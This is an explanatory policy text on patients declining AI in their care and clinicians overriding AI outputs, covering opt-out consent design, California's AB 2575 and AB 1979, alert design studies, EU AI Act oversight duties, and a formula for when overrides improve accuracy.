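Patients have been refusing data sharing for longer than they have been refusing AI, and their experience suggests that a right to refuse can be hard to use. The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026) describes what happened when Alex Rosenblat, a researcher and reporter, registered for an online appointment at a women's clinic in Virginia in October 2025. The privacy notice said she could refuse to let the clinic share her records through a health information exchange, a network that lets providers search for a patient's records elsewhere. It mentioned an opt-out form but didn't link to it. The only choice at the end was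 "I accept", and an error message stopped her when she tried to continue without selecting it.

Rosenblat emailed the address in the notice and got a helpful reply the same day. But the company might not process her request before the appointment, and opting out would not affect anything already shared. After a second email, the company opted her out in advance. She then pressed "I accept" and typed her refusal into the box meant for her name.

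This was probably legal. Florida and New York require explicit consent before providers share records through an exchange, while Arizona and Maryland allow sharing by default if patients are told and can opt out. Virginia has no specific rule. Federal privacy law only requires providers to ask patients to acknowledge the privacy notice, but doesn't forbid them from insisting that patients do so.

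Rosenblat also could not find out who had designed the form. The clinic used one company for registration software and another for management services, and six months later it had switched to a third for registration. None of the three gave The Markup a clear answer about who was responsible. Patients could easily have the same problem with an AI opt-out, since clinics would probably add it to the same registration software.

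By October 2026 Rosenblat had registered at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states. Rosenblat (2026), in *Patients*, reports that opting out was sometimes simple and sometimes extremely convoluted. According to The Markup, opting out at one major hospital involved a notary, and staff gave wrong information.

A successful opt-out can also do less, or more, than the patient intended. Three hospital systems' instructions for Care Everywhere, Epic's network for exchanging records, show how:

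- UR Medicine's *Care Everywhere Refusal (“Opt-out”)* is a form that patients must post, and it doesn't remove data that the hospital has already shared or received.
- UConn Health's *Tools for Sharing Your Medical Records* (2023) warns that the hospital may still lawfully share records by other means.
- UI Health treats the choice as all or nothing, so a patient who wants to protect her reproductive health records must also withhold everything else from the exchange.

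None of these opt-outs would keep AI out of a patient's care. The hospital could still run its own risk scores on her, possibly without her earlier results held by another hospital.

The Markup's reporting also suggests who refuses. Rosenblat interviewed privacy-minded patients, some of them doctors and nurses, who deliberately leave privacy notices unsigned. Other patients, including a privacy lawyer, feared that objecting would mark them as difficult and make it harder to get care. Rosenblat expected most of her interviewees to press "I accept" even if they wanted their records kept private. A low opt-out rate can therefore reflect a badly designed form or a fear of annoying staff as much as agreement.

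### Opt-in, opt-out or notice only

A clinic can ask each patient before using a tool, use it unless the patient objects, or tell patients about it without offering a choice.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out | Notice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for staff | Asking everyone | Dealing with those who object | Very little |
| Likely use of the tool | Lower, since some people never reply | High, since most people leave a default alone | Everyone |
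| Who is worse off | People who would have agreed but didn't reply | People who object but can't manage the process | Everyone who objects |

Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients a year. Asking each of them takes two minutes, or 333 hours in total. With an opt-out, if 2% of patients object and each needs ten minutes, the total is 33 hours. But some of that saving may come from patients who would have said no if asked. More than half of the adults in the Verasight poll wanted to be asked each time.

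Opt-in suits an AI scribe, because the doctor is already talking to the patient and can easily work without it. Opt-out makes more sense for screening software, because many people would never return a consent form and could miss a more accurate reading. An opt-out is fair only if refusing takes no more effort than accepting, for example if patients can refuse by ticking a box on the invitation. Lior Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told The Markup that courts in other privacy cases have declined to recognise an opt-out that is possible in theory but too burdensome in practice.

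If a hospital can't or won't switch off a tool for one patient, such as a sepsis score built into the record system, the honest choice is only to notify patients that the tool is used. The notice should state plainly that they can't opt out.

### A consultation in which the patient says no

Temsah and colleagues suggest six steps for a doctor whose patient refuses the use of a language model, and the same steps work for other AI tools. Suppose a 58-year-old woman who has had stomach pain for weeks tells a hospital doctor, "I don't want AI used on me."

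The doctor first asks the woman what worries her. She has read about a data breach and doesn't want an outside company to have a recording of her. She also wants the doctor to make the diagnosis herself. She doesn't object to software in general. If the doctor had taken what the woman first said literally, she might have cancelled a scan that the woman was happy to have.

Next the doctor tells her where AI would come into her care, which of those uses she can avoid, and what that would cost her:

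| Use | Can she avoid it? | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Yes | The doctor types, which leaves a little less time to talk |
| Language model that suggests diagnoses | Yes | The doctor checks the guidelines herself and phones a colleague if unsure |
| Software that marks up the CT scan | Yes, if a radiologist is free | The result comes tomorrow instead of this afternoon |
| AI that builds the image inside the scanner | No, unless she declines the scan | An ultrasound, which may show less |
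| Risk score for inpatients | No | Nurses also check her in the usual way |

The doctor should describe these downsides neutrally. "You'll get the result tomorrow" gives the woman a fact she can use, while "I can't promise we won't miss something" is likely to frighten her into agreeing. A doctor who doesn't know how much the CT software adds should say so.

The woman refuses the scribe and the language model. She accepts the CT software because she wants the result today, once the doctor has confirmed that the hospital runs it on its own computers. The doctor then writes down what they have agreed:

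> The patient declines audio recording and any entry of her details into a language model because she does not want outside companies to hold her data. She agrees to have software read today's CT scan. She knows that the inpatient risk score cannot be switched off. Staff should ask her again before using any other AI tool.

The note covers each use separately, so the next doctor doesn't have to guess what "no AI" meant. It also includes her reason, which helps the doctor judge tools that nobody mentioned. She might not mind a new program that runs inside the hospital, but she would probably object to one that sends her records to an outside company.

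#### Where the agreement breaks down

The agreement is most likely to fail when the woman moves to another department. Many record systems have a prominent field for allergies, but a hospital may have nowhere to record a refusal of AI except in a doctor's free-text note. If she is admitted that evening, the ward doctor may start an AI scribe without reading that note. Some doctors now read an AI summary instead of the notes. The summary could leave out her refusal, and producing it might already have broken the agreement.

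A refusal is harder to honour when the software starts automatically. If the woman had refused the CT software, a note in her chart would not have stopped it from analysing the scan as soon as the image arrived. The radiologist could have hidden the software's marks, but only if she knew about the refusal and hadn't already seen them. To honour such a refusal, the hospital needs a setting that the imaging system checks before it runs the software.

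A hospital could fix much of this by adding a field for refusals, with a separate entry for each kind of tool, and making it as visible as an allergy. It would have to transfer the entries whenever it changed suppliers, or patients would have to refuse again. It should also test the field, for example by checking the system logs for 20 recorded refusals each month to see whether the tools ran anyway. If they did, the hospital should tell the patient, delete any recording it lawfully can, and offer a new reading by someone who hasn't seen the tool's output.

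## Whether clinicians may override an output or decline a tool

A patient who asks her doctor to work without a language model relies on the doctor being free to set it aside. Clinicians need the same freedom to protect patients who have never heard of the tool, for example when a nurse thinks an alert is wrong. How much freedom they have depends on professional duty, the law and their employer.

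Clinicians can refuse AI in three ways. They can override an output by rejecting or changing it for one patient. They can decline a tool, which means they stop using it altogether. They can also act together to oppose a tool's deployment, usually through a union or a professional body.

### What professional duty supports

Scientific American describes an override in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. An AI system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure as a possible sepsis case, and a supervising nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear much fluid, so the infusion might have put fluid in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

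Professional duty required Hart to refuse. He owed the woman competent care, and would have been at fault if he had given her fluids he had good reason to think would harm her. The same duty requires a nurse who has no particular reason to doubt an alert to go and check the patient.

Hart objected to the standard treatment that came with the alert. He may not have been rejecting the alert itself, and the woman could have had sepsis. A hospital that lets nurses override alerts should therefore also let them question the protocols that come with them.

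Declining a tool, unlike overriding an output, requires a reason that applies beyond a single patient. A clinician might decline a tool because nobody has tested it on patients like hers, or because she hasn't been trained to use it safely. Both reasons follow from her duty to practise competently. A doctor who keeps finding errors in an ambient scribe's notes has sufficient reason to stop using it.

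If a tool makes a clinician more accurate, however, her decision to decline it can harm her patients. Suppose again that a radiologist working alone misses 10 of every 100 cancers and would miss 5 with software. If she reads 10,000 scans a year and 1% of them show cancer, declining the software means five more missed cancers every year. A patient who refuses the software accepts that risk for herself, but the radiologist would be imposing it on people who had no say. She is also badly placed to judge whether she needs the software, since she may never hear about the cancers she missed. Professional autonomy is a weak reason for declining the software unless the hospital has failed to test it.

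A nurse can't decline a sepsis score that is built into the record system. She can only ignore its alerts, which may be worse for patients than having no alerts, because her colleagues will assume someone is responding.

Collective opposition suits problems that no single clinician can fix, such as a badly chosen threshold or too few staff to answer the alerts. Nurses have a professional duty to speak up for their patients. Carmen Comsti of the California Nurses Association, a union, told Capitol Weekly that this advocacy is "quite literally in their scope of practice". Acting together gives them more leverage. Melissa Beebe, for example, could question UC Davis about its chest sensor before launch because her union's contract entitled her to a discussion.

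Unions also aim to protect jobs. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed a bill that she said would ensure AI tools "do not replace our jobs". This aim is legitimate, but it is different from a professional duty to patients, and the two would conflict if a tool saved lives with fewer staff.

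### Declining a tool and conscientious objection

A doctor who declines a tool can look like a conscientious objector, someone who refuses on moral grounds to take part in a lawful procedure such as an abortion. Professional bodies commonly accept conscientious objection if the doctor tells patients early, doesn't stop them from getting the procedure elsewhere and still treats them in an emergency.

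Conscientious objection is a misleading comparison for most refusals of AI. A doctor who objects to abortion may well agree that the procedure is safe, whereas a nurse who objects to a sepsis score usually thinks that it doesn't work, and a test could show whether she is right. The hospital should answer her with evidence instead of an exemption. If she is right, it should change or withdraw the tool for everyone, since excusing her alone would leave other nurses' patients at risk. If she is wrong, excusing her would leave her own patients worse off.

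Some refusals are moral, though. A therapist may believe that what patients tell her should never reach a software company, however secure its computers are. A doctor who works for an insurer may refuse to sign denials based on a prediction of how long the average patient needs care. In one respect, the therapist has a better claim than a doctor who objects to abortion, because her patients still get the therapy they came for. A clinic should accommodate her if the care is as good and her colleagues don't have to take on much extra work. She probably couldn't rely on American conscience laws, which mostly concern particular procedures such as abortion and sterilisation.

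### How the power to override can be empty

Hospitals rarely tell clinicians that they must obey an AI tool. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of hospitals, doctors' groups and health plans told state senators that health professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility". But Liz Ortega, the California Assembly member who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that nurses had described a "double bind" to her, in which they get the blame if they follow a wrong output and risk retaliation if they override it.

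An employer can discourage overrides without threatening anyone. Suppose a hospital requires nurses to answer every sepsis alert. A nurse can accept an alert and order a blood test with one click, but dismissing it requires a five-minute call to a doctor. If she gets 14 alerts in a shift and one in seven is right, as in the Boston test of Epic's model, dismissing the 12 false ones takes an hour. She has the right to dismiss them, but on a busy ward she will probably order some blood tests she thinks are unnecessary.

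Performance targets can have the same effect. A lawsuit filed in 2023 concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients' families accuse UnitedHealth, which insures many older Americans through private Medicare plans, of using the program to end payment too early. They allege that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so an employee held to that target could hardly ever act on a disagreement with the program.

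UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, courts assume the allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that UnitedHealth treated its employees this way.

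Employers can also use software to monitor staff. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, has a hoarse voice and has struggled with technology that scores her empathy. A hospital could similarly rank nurses by the share of alerts they accept, and a nurse near the bottom would not need a formal warning to start accepting more.

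It is hard to say how common such pressure is. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024, and 29% said they could not override an AI system's assessment when they disagreed with it. The sample was not random, nurses who dislike AI had more reason to answer, and the union was campaigning for limits on the technology. The figure also doesn't distinguish nurses whose software had no override button from nurses whose managers forbade them to use one. It is therefore a poor estimate for American nurses as a whole. Hospitals say all clinicians can override these systems, but even if the true share were only a third as large, about one nurse in ten could not.

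### California's AB 2575

Ortega introduced AB 2575 in February 2026 to deal with this pressure. The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. Its first aim was to tell clinicians more about the tools they use, and its second was to protect them when they disagreed with one. (A third part dealt with lawsuits over harm to patients.)

#### The notice that disappeared

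The 23 April version of the bill, reproduced in California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), required hospitals and clinics to give written notice to everyone who used a clinical decision support system or saw its outputs. The notice had to cover the tool's intended use, known risks and limits, inputs, training data, validation and performance. It also had to tell workers that they could override an output if they judged this necessary to meet the standard of care, which is the level of care the law expects of a competent clinician. Hospitals and clinics had to give staff the notice when hiring them and at least 90 days before introducing a new tool or materially changing an existing one. This version no longer included a separate duty to inform patients.

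The 90-day notice would have given nurses time to object while the hospital could still reverse its decision. In June, however, Ortega accepted a much weaker duty, set out in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). Hospitals would keep a list of their tools and give summaries to staff who asked, but the notice and the statement about overrides were gone. A nurse would have had no reason to ask about a tool unless she already knew it might be faulty.

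The hospital association's coalition still objected in August, arguing that the required fields suited modern AI models but made little sense for older systems, and that small providers serving poor patients were least able to handle the paperwork. Sarah Rahman, a doctor and the chief medical information officer at Highland Hospital in Oakland, told Capitol Weekly that she agreed with the bill's intent but feared the burden of treating low-risk and high-risk tools alike. By the end of August, legislators had removed the notice duty altogether.

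#### Protection from retaliation

The final text of AB 2575 covered both sides of the double bind by forbidding employers to retaliate or discriminate against a worker "based solely on" her overriding an output or relying on one. A worker who believed her employer had broken the rule could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could investigate and fine the employer.

Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within their scope of practice (the tasks their licence allows) and follow their employer's written policies. But the text exempted them from any policy that required them to accept an output or refrain from overriding it. Without that exemption, a hospital could have made the protection useless by requiring nurses to follow every alert and disciplining those who didn't.

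Because of the word "solely", a hospital that wanted to punish a nurse for overriding alerts could have looked for a second reason, such as late paperwork. The Labor Commissioner could have considered whether that reason was genuine, but the nurse would have faced months of uncertainty first.

#### The case for and against

The unions saw AB 2575 as a way to keep nurses able to catch mistakes. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said in the National Nurses United statement that nurses catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. Comsti complained that nurses can't check many tools properly because they don't know the inputs and nobody has reviewed the tools the way the FDA reviews medical devices. Her complaint supports the notice duty that was removed more than the protection that remained, since a right to override is less useful to a nurse who doesn't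 know when to use it.

The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the bill alongside the hospitals. The bill would have protected clinical judgement, but it would also have applied to doctors' own practices as employers. The coalition's main objection was that it would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override outputs and stop hospitals from dealing with workers who did so badly. Capitol Weekly reported that, in July, state agencies estimated the bill would cost the Labor Commissioner's Office $3 million to $7 million a year and the Department of Public Health up to $3.6 million.

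LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that on 28 August the bill got 18 votes in the Senate, with 10 against, and fell three short of a majority of the 40 senators. Senators agreed to reconsider it, and both houses passed it three days later.

#### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the bill's retaliation rules would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. His veto message did not mention the part on lawsuits.

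Newsom's reason is weaker against the final text than against the earlier versions. Under the final text, the commissioner would have had to decide only why the employer acted as it did, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. The commissioner's findings would not have settled a malpractice case or a dispute over a licence.

But that question is hard to answer without making a medical judgment. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse after she overrides an alert and the patient goes into septic shock. The hospital says it dismissed her for a careless assessment, and she says it was for the override. If the hospital kept other nurses whose assessments were just as poor, the override was probably the real reason, but somebody has to judge whether those assessments were just as poor. The commissioner could have asked the state's nursing board for an opinion. A future bill could require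 this, which would meet most of Newsom's objection.

### What AB 1979 requires instead

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, a bill by Assembly member Mia Bonta that the California Nurses Association had also sponsored. According to Reed Smith, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when a clinical decision support system informs their care. It also bars these facilities from letting AI perform by itself any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

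| | AB 2575 as passed | AB 1979 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | No retaliation solely for overriding or relying on an output | Reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement |
| Hospital policies that forbid overrides | No defence for the employer | Not mentioned |
| Notice to staff about a tool's limits | None | None |
| What a punished worker can do | Complain to the Labor Commissioner | Nothing specific |
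| Status | Vetoed | In force from January 2027 |

A hospital that forbade its nurses to override alerts would probably break the new law, since the nurses would no longer be exercising independent judgement. The law is harder to apply to less direct pressure. It doesn't specify whether reasonable steps include giving nurses enough time to dismiss false alerts, or keeping override rates out of their appraisals.

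Amendments had also weakened AB 1979 considerably before it passed. Until July, the bill required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a tool's output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. Opponents of that version, including Epic, called it too rigid and said it failed to distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. The California Hospital Association became neutral after the changes, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

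The July version also set out penalties for hospitals and clinics, but the signed text has none. The signed text makes doctors who break the rule answerable to the state's medical boards, and it lets licensing boards seek a court order if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The duty to preserve independent judgement falls on hospitals, but the enforcement clause singles out doctors. The law leaves regulators' general powers intact, so they may be able to use those against a hospital.

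Other Californian laws fill part of the gap. The state already forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who report concerns about patient safety. This could protect a nurse who complained that a tool kept missing sepsis, but a nurse who only dismissed an alert might not count as having reported a concern. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom also signed a law that forbids employers to rely only on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone. Under that law, a hospital could not use software alone to decide to dismiss a nurse for her override rate, but a manager who had read the software's report could still dismiss her.

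A third new law, SB 503, requires developers to give hospitals documentation on a tool's intended uses, testing, limitations and risk of bias. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome this because developers are generally unwilling to provide it. The firm's summary includes no requirement that hospitals share the documentation with their nurses. The notice removed from AB 2575 was meant to give nurses that information.

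### Whether protection would shield bad judgement

Any rule that protects clinicians who rightly override an AI tool will also protect some who override it wrongly. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* describes the bill as preventing a hospital from acting against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". In April, a committee of the Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, discussed whether the bill might shift all professional accountability from workers to employers. If an AI tool is usually right, many overrides will be mistakes, and patients need the hospital to notice and correct the clinicians who make them.

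Supporters reply that a law can limit its protection to decisions that clinicians make in good faith and within their scope of practice. This would exclude a nurse who dismisses alerts without looking at the patient because they annoy her. But it would protect a nurse who puts patients in danger because she sincerely believes that young adults don't get sepsis. She is acting in good faith, and assessing patients is within her scope of practice.

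AB 2575 had a stricter limit because it left the standard of care in place. The hospital could have disciplined this nurse for an assessment that no competent nurse would have made. It could also have acted against a nurse who dismissed alerts more readily for Black patients, because the bill preserved the state's ban on discrimination by licensed professionals. The hospital association's description therefore goes too far, although the association could fairly say a hospital would have had to justify its reasons to a state official.

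The hospital association is also wrong to judge an override by whether the patient comes to harm. The flagged patient who had just come back from physiotherapy had about a 5% chance of sepsis. A nurse who dismisses 100 such alerts will be wrong about five times, even if every decision is reasonable. If the hospital disciplines her each time a patient comes to harm, she can protect herself only by acting on every alert, and about 95 patients will have tests or antibiotics they don't need. To treat her fairly, the hospital should judge whether she checked the patient and had a good reason, given what she could have known at the time.

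The coalition's worry about peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's decisions, is more convincing. A hospital that finds a nurse dismissing too many true alerts should be able to review the cases with her and retrain her. AB 2575 did not define retaliation, so a cautious hospital might have avoided even that. Legislators could solve this by stating that review and retraining are not retaliation, while dismissal, demotion and loss of shifts can be. With that addition and the standard of care as the limit, the objection is not a good reason to leave overrides unprotected, because hospitals could still correct bad judgement. Protection would also remove nurses' incentive to follow outputs they believe are wrong.

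### The federal bill and union contracts

After California's veto, clinicians could still gain protection through federal law or their employment contracts. The Right to Override Act (S. 2997), a bill in the US Senate, would give health professionals the right to override AI outputs and protect them from retaliation for doing so. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

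Nurses have had more success through bargaining. In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three private hospital groups in New York City, and their demands included limits on AI. The contracts that ended the strike in February included safeguards on AI, along with pay rises and protection from workplace violence. Even a modest contract term can help, as Beebe's right to a discussion did at UC Davis.

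Contracts can also deal with Newsom's objection to AB 2575. When a union challenges a dismissal, the dispute usually goes to an arbitrator whom both sides help choose. The arbitrator can hear evidence from experienced nurses about whether an override was reasonable. A contract can cover things that a retaliation law would miss, such as how many alerts one nurse has to answer in a shift. But it protects only the staff the union represents, and most American nurses and doctors have no union.

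## How overrides are designed and whether they improve decisions

A law or union contract can protect a nurse who overrides an alert, but it doesn't make the override quick or correct. How long an override takes depends mostly on how the developer and hospital set up the screen. Whether the patient benefits depends on how often the nurse is right when she and the tool disagree.

Much of the research on override design concerns prescribing alerts, which warn a doctor about an allergy, a dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Most of these alerts follow rules that people wrote, while AI tools use patterns learned from records. But doctors respond to both on the same screens and under the same time pressure.

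### Soft stops and hard stops

A soft stop is an alert that the clinician can dismiss. A hard stop blocks the action until someone else approves it or the clinician meets a set condition.

Soft stops rarely delay treatment, but clinicians learn to click past them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% and warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so clinicians miss alerts that could prevent harm.

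*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop, which Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began in 2006 and published in 2010. Warfarin, a blood thinner, is more likely to cause bleeding if the patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered one of these drugs for a patient already on the other, the software blocked the order. The clinician could get past the block only by phoning the pharmacy or recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the comparison group, pharmacists phoned clinicians to warn them, which was already hospital policy.

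Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the hard stops, against 13.5% of the equivalent orders in the comparison group. But two patients got their warfarin late, a third waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as preventive treatment. The ethics board, which had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group, stopped the trial early.

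The hard stops appeared for only 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had a treatment delayed or left out. The trial therefore shows that a block can hold up necessary treatment even when clinicians have two ways around it. It doesn't show that the alert did more harm than good, because none of the four seems to have had an infection or clot as a result, and the trial didn't measure how many bleeds the alert prevented. The alert also became less effective after the first three months.

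Later research on prescribing alerts is more favourable, though much of it is weak. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. The benefit appeared in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials. Prescribing also improved in all four studies of passive alerts, which appear on screen without requiring a response, so alerts can influence doctors without interrupting them.

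A hard stop makes the most sense when an order is almost never right and a delay would do little harm, as with a tenfold overdose of a routine drug. Few AI outputs are reliable enough to justify a hard stop. For example, a sepsis alert that is right one time in seven is too unreliable to block a clinician from proceeding.

### Asking for a reason

Many systems require clinicians to pick a reason from a list before overriding an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how doctors at 15 primary care clinics responded to such an alert. It appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, and recommended starting a drug or raising the dose. The doctor had to accept the recommendation, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. The researchers call this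 a hard stop, although doctors could override the alert by giving any reason.

The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%). Their most common reasons were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible things to do at the start of a visit, which suggests the alert came too soon. One doctor complained that they had not met the patient yet, and another asked in capital letters to have an alert removed because it held up the visit.

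Doctors' reasons for overriding an alert are most useful when they point to something the hospital can fix. Some doctors wrote that the patient had previously reacted severely to the recommended type of drug, or did not have kidney disease. Others wrote that they weren't the patient's regular doctor, so the alert had gone to the wrong person.

The main drawback of requiring a reason is the time it takes, and doctors who are short of time find ways to avoid giving one. Doctors could defer the alert without explanation, and in 18 cases they did so more than once. One free-text comment contained only the letter x. A hospital will probably learn more from a short list of reasons that it reviews every month than from a long list that nobody checks.

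Doctors can accept alerts as carelessly as they override them. The alert came with orders already ticked, and doctors who accepted it signed only about a third of those orders. In four cases a doctor appears to have signed one by mistake. One of these patients found a blood pressure drug she had never taken on her medication list. An interface that makes accepting much easier than overriding can therefore cause errors.

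### Showing the output before or after the clinician's own judgement

Software is a better check on a radiologist if she records her own reading before seeing its marks. This also lets the hospital see whether the software's output changed her mind. But it takes longer. In the department imagined earlier, where a scan took four minutes with software and ten without, reading every scan unaided first would cancel out the time saved.

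Showing the output later can also make it less useful. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a recommendation may not influence experts who have already formed a judgement. A hospital could compromise by asking radiologists to read a random sample of scans unaided, plus any scans for which a mistake would be especially serious. The random sample would also show how well they still read without help.

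Another approach is to leave out the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues built screens for doctors treating sepsis in intensive care, where guidelines leave much uncertain, such as how much fluid to give. The screens showed, for example, what was unusual about the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, or the patient's risk under a plan the doctor selected. They interviewed six care teams and watched 25 doctors work through difficult cases. The information influenced the doctors in different ways, for instance by helping them resolve a contradiction or consider an alternative.

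These screens don't give the doctor a single answer to accept or reject, which reduces the pressure to defer to the tool. But a misleading comparison with other patients could still lead her to choose the wrong treatment, and the error wouldn't show up in the log because she hadn't overridden anything. The study examined how doctors reasoned and did not measure whether patients did better.

### Escalating a disagreement

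*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, while fearing a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. Overriding the output takes more work than accepting it, even if she is confident the lump is harmless.

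A quick second opinion would let her share that work. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system that reads prostate scans and sends uncertain cases for manual review. If the image is poor or the output doesn't fit the scan, the user should pass the case to a radiologist and record why.

Escalation takes a senior clinician's time and must be fast enough to inform the decision. Adam Hart's dispute over fluids for the dialysis patient ended safely because a doctor happened to overhear it. Hospitals should give staff the name and number of someone to call, rather than rely on luck. They shouldn't require a call for every override, because that would discourage justified ones.

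### Logging overrides and reporting them to the developer

To learn from an override, a hospital needs to know what the output was, which version of the tool produced it, what the clinician did instead and what happened to the patient. Record systems don't always keep this information. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners in which the system didn't store the original order when an alert led a clinician to change it. The researchers therefore couldn't document the mistakes the alerts had caught.

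Logs can also reveal faults in the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a prompt to check a new inpatient's home medications, which also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Outpatient clinicians who dismissed the prompt were right to do so, and retraining them would not have helped.

The hospital should report such faults to the developer, which may be the only party able to correct them. But the logs will be less accurate if staff who fear punishment accept outputs they doubt. One solution is to remove clinicians' names from the records given to the developer and the safety committee.

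### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act turns several of these design choices into legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Until these rules reach medical devices in August 2028, EU clinicians depend on a device regulation that contains no specific duty of human oversight, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*.

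The European Commission's *Article 26* requires hospitals to support the staff they assign to oversee a system and to keep any system logs they control for at least six months. If a hospital has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

The Act gives clinicians a firmer basis for overriding than California's AB 1979 does, but it doesn't guarantee that they have time to do it. Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources to implement oversight, so a hospital could install software with a working override button and have one nurse respond to 40 alerts a shift. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* points out that the clinician is accountable for overseeing a system that often neither she nor the hospital can independently verify.

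Suspending a tool also requires planning. Dennstädt and colleagues recommend that the staff who oversee a system have the authority and the technical means to deactivate it. If a night-shift nurse sees the same impossible score on six patients, she should know whom to phone, and that person should be able to switch the tool off that night. But switching off a sepsis alert also removes its correct warnings, so the ward needs a substitute, such as extra rounds of checks. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, oversight is meaningful only if, among other things, clinicians can work safely when the system is unavailable.

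### When overriding helps

A simple formula shows when overrides make decisions more accurate. Let *a* be the probability that the tool is correct. The clinician overrides correct outputs at rate *q* and wrong ones at rate *p*. When she overrides a wrong output, her replacement is correct with probability *c*.

The final decision can be correct in two ways. Either the tool is right and she leaves its output alone, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *q*), or the tool is wrong and she replaces its output with the correct answer, which has probability (1 − *a*)*pc*. Adding them gives:

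Final accuracy = *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*pc*

If she accepted everything, the accuracy would be *a*. Overriding therefore helps only if the errors she corrects outnumber the ones she introduces:

(1 − *a*)*pc* > *aq*, or *pc* ÷ *q* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

Suppose that a tool is right 90% of the time, a clinician overrides 5% of its right outputs, and 80% of her replacements for wrong outputs are correct. If she overrides 40% of the wrong outputs, the final accuracy is 0.855 + 0.032 = 0.887, which is worse than the tool alone. If she overrides 70% of them, it is 0.855 + 0.056 = 0.911, which is better. She matches the tool's accuracy if she overrides about 56% of its wrong outputs.

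Overriding is harder to do well when the tool is good, because most outputs are right and even a small rate of mistaken overrides can outweigh a much higher rate of corrections. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, overrides improve decisions only if *pc* is more than 9 times *q*. The threshold rises to 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. A clinician whose overrides improved decisions with last year's version of a tool could therefore make them worse with a more accurate version this year, even if she works in the same way.

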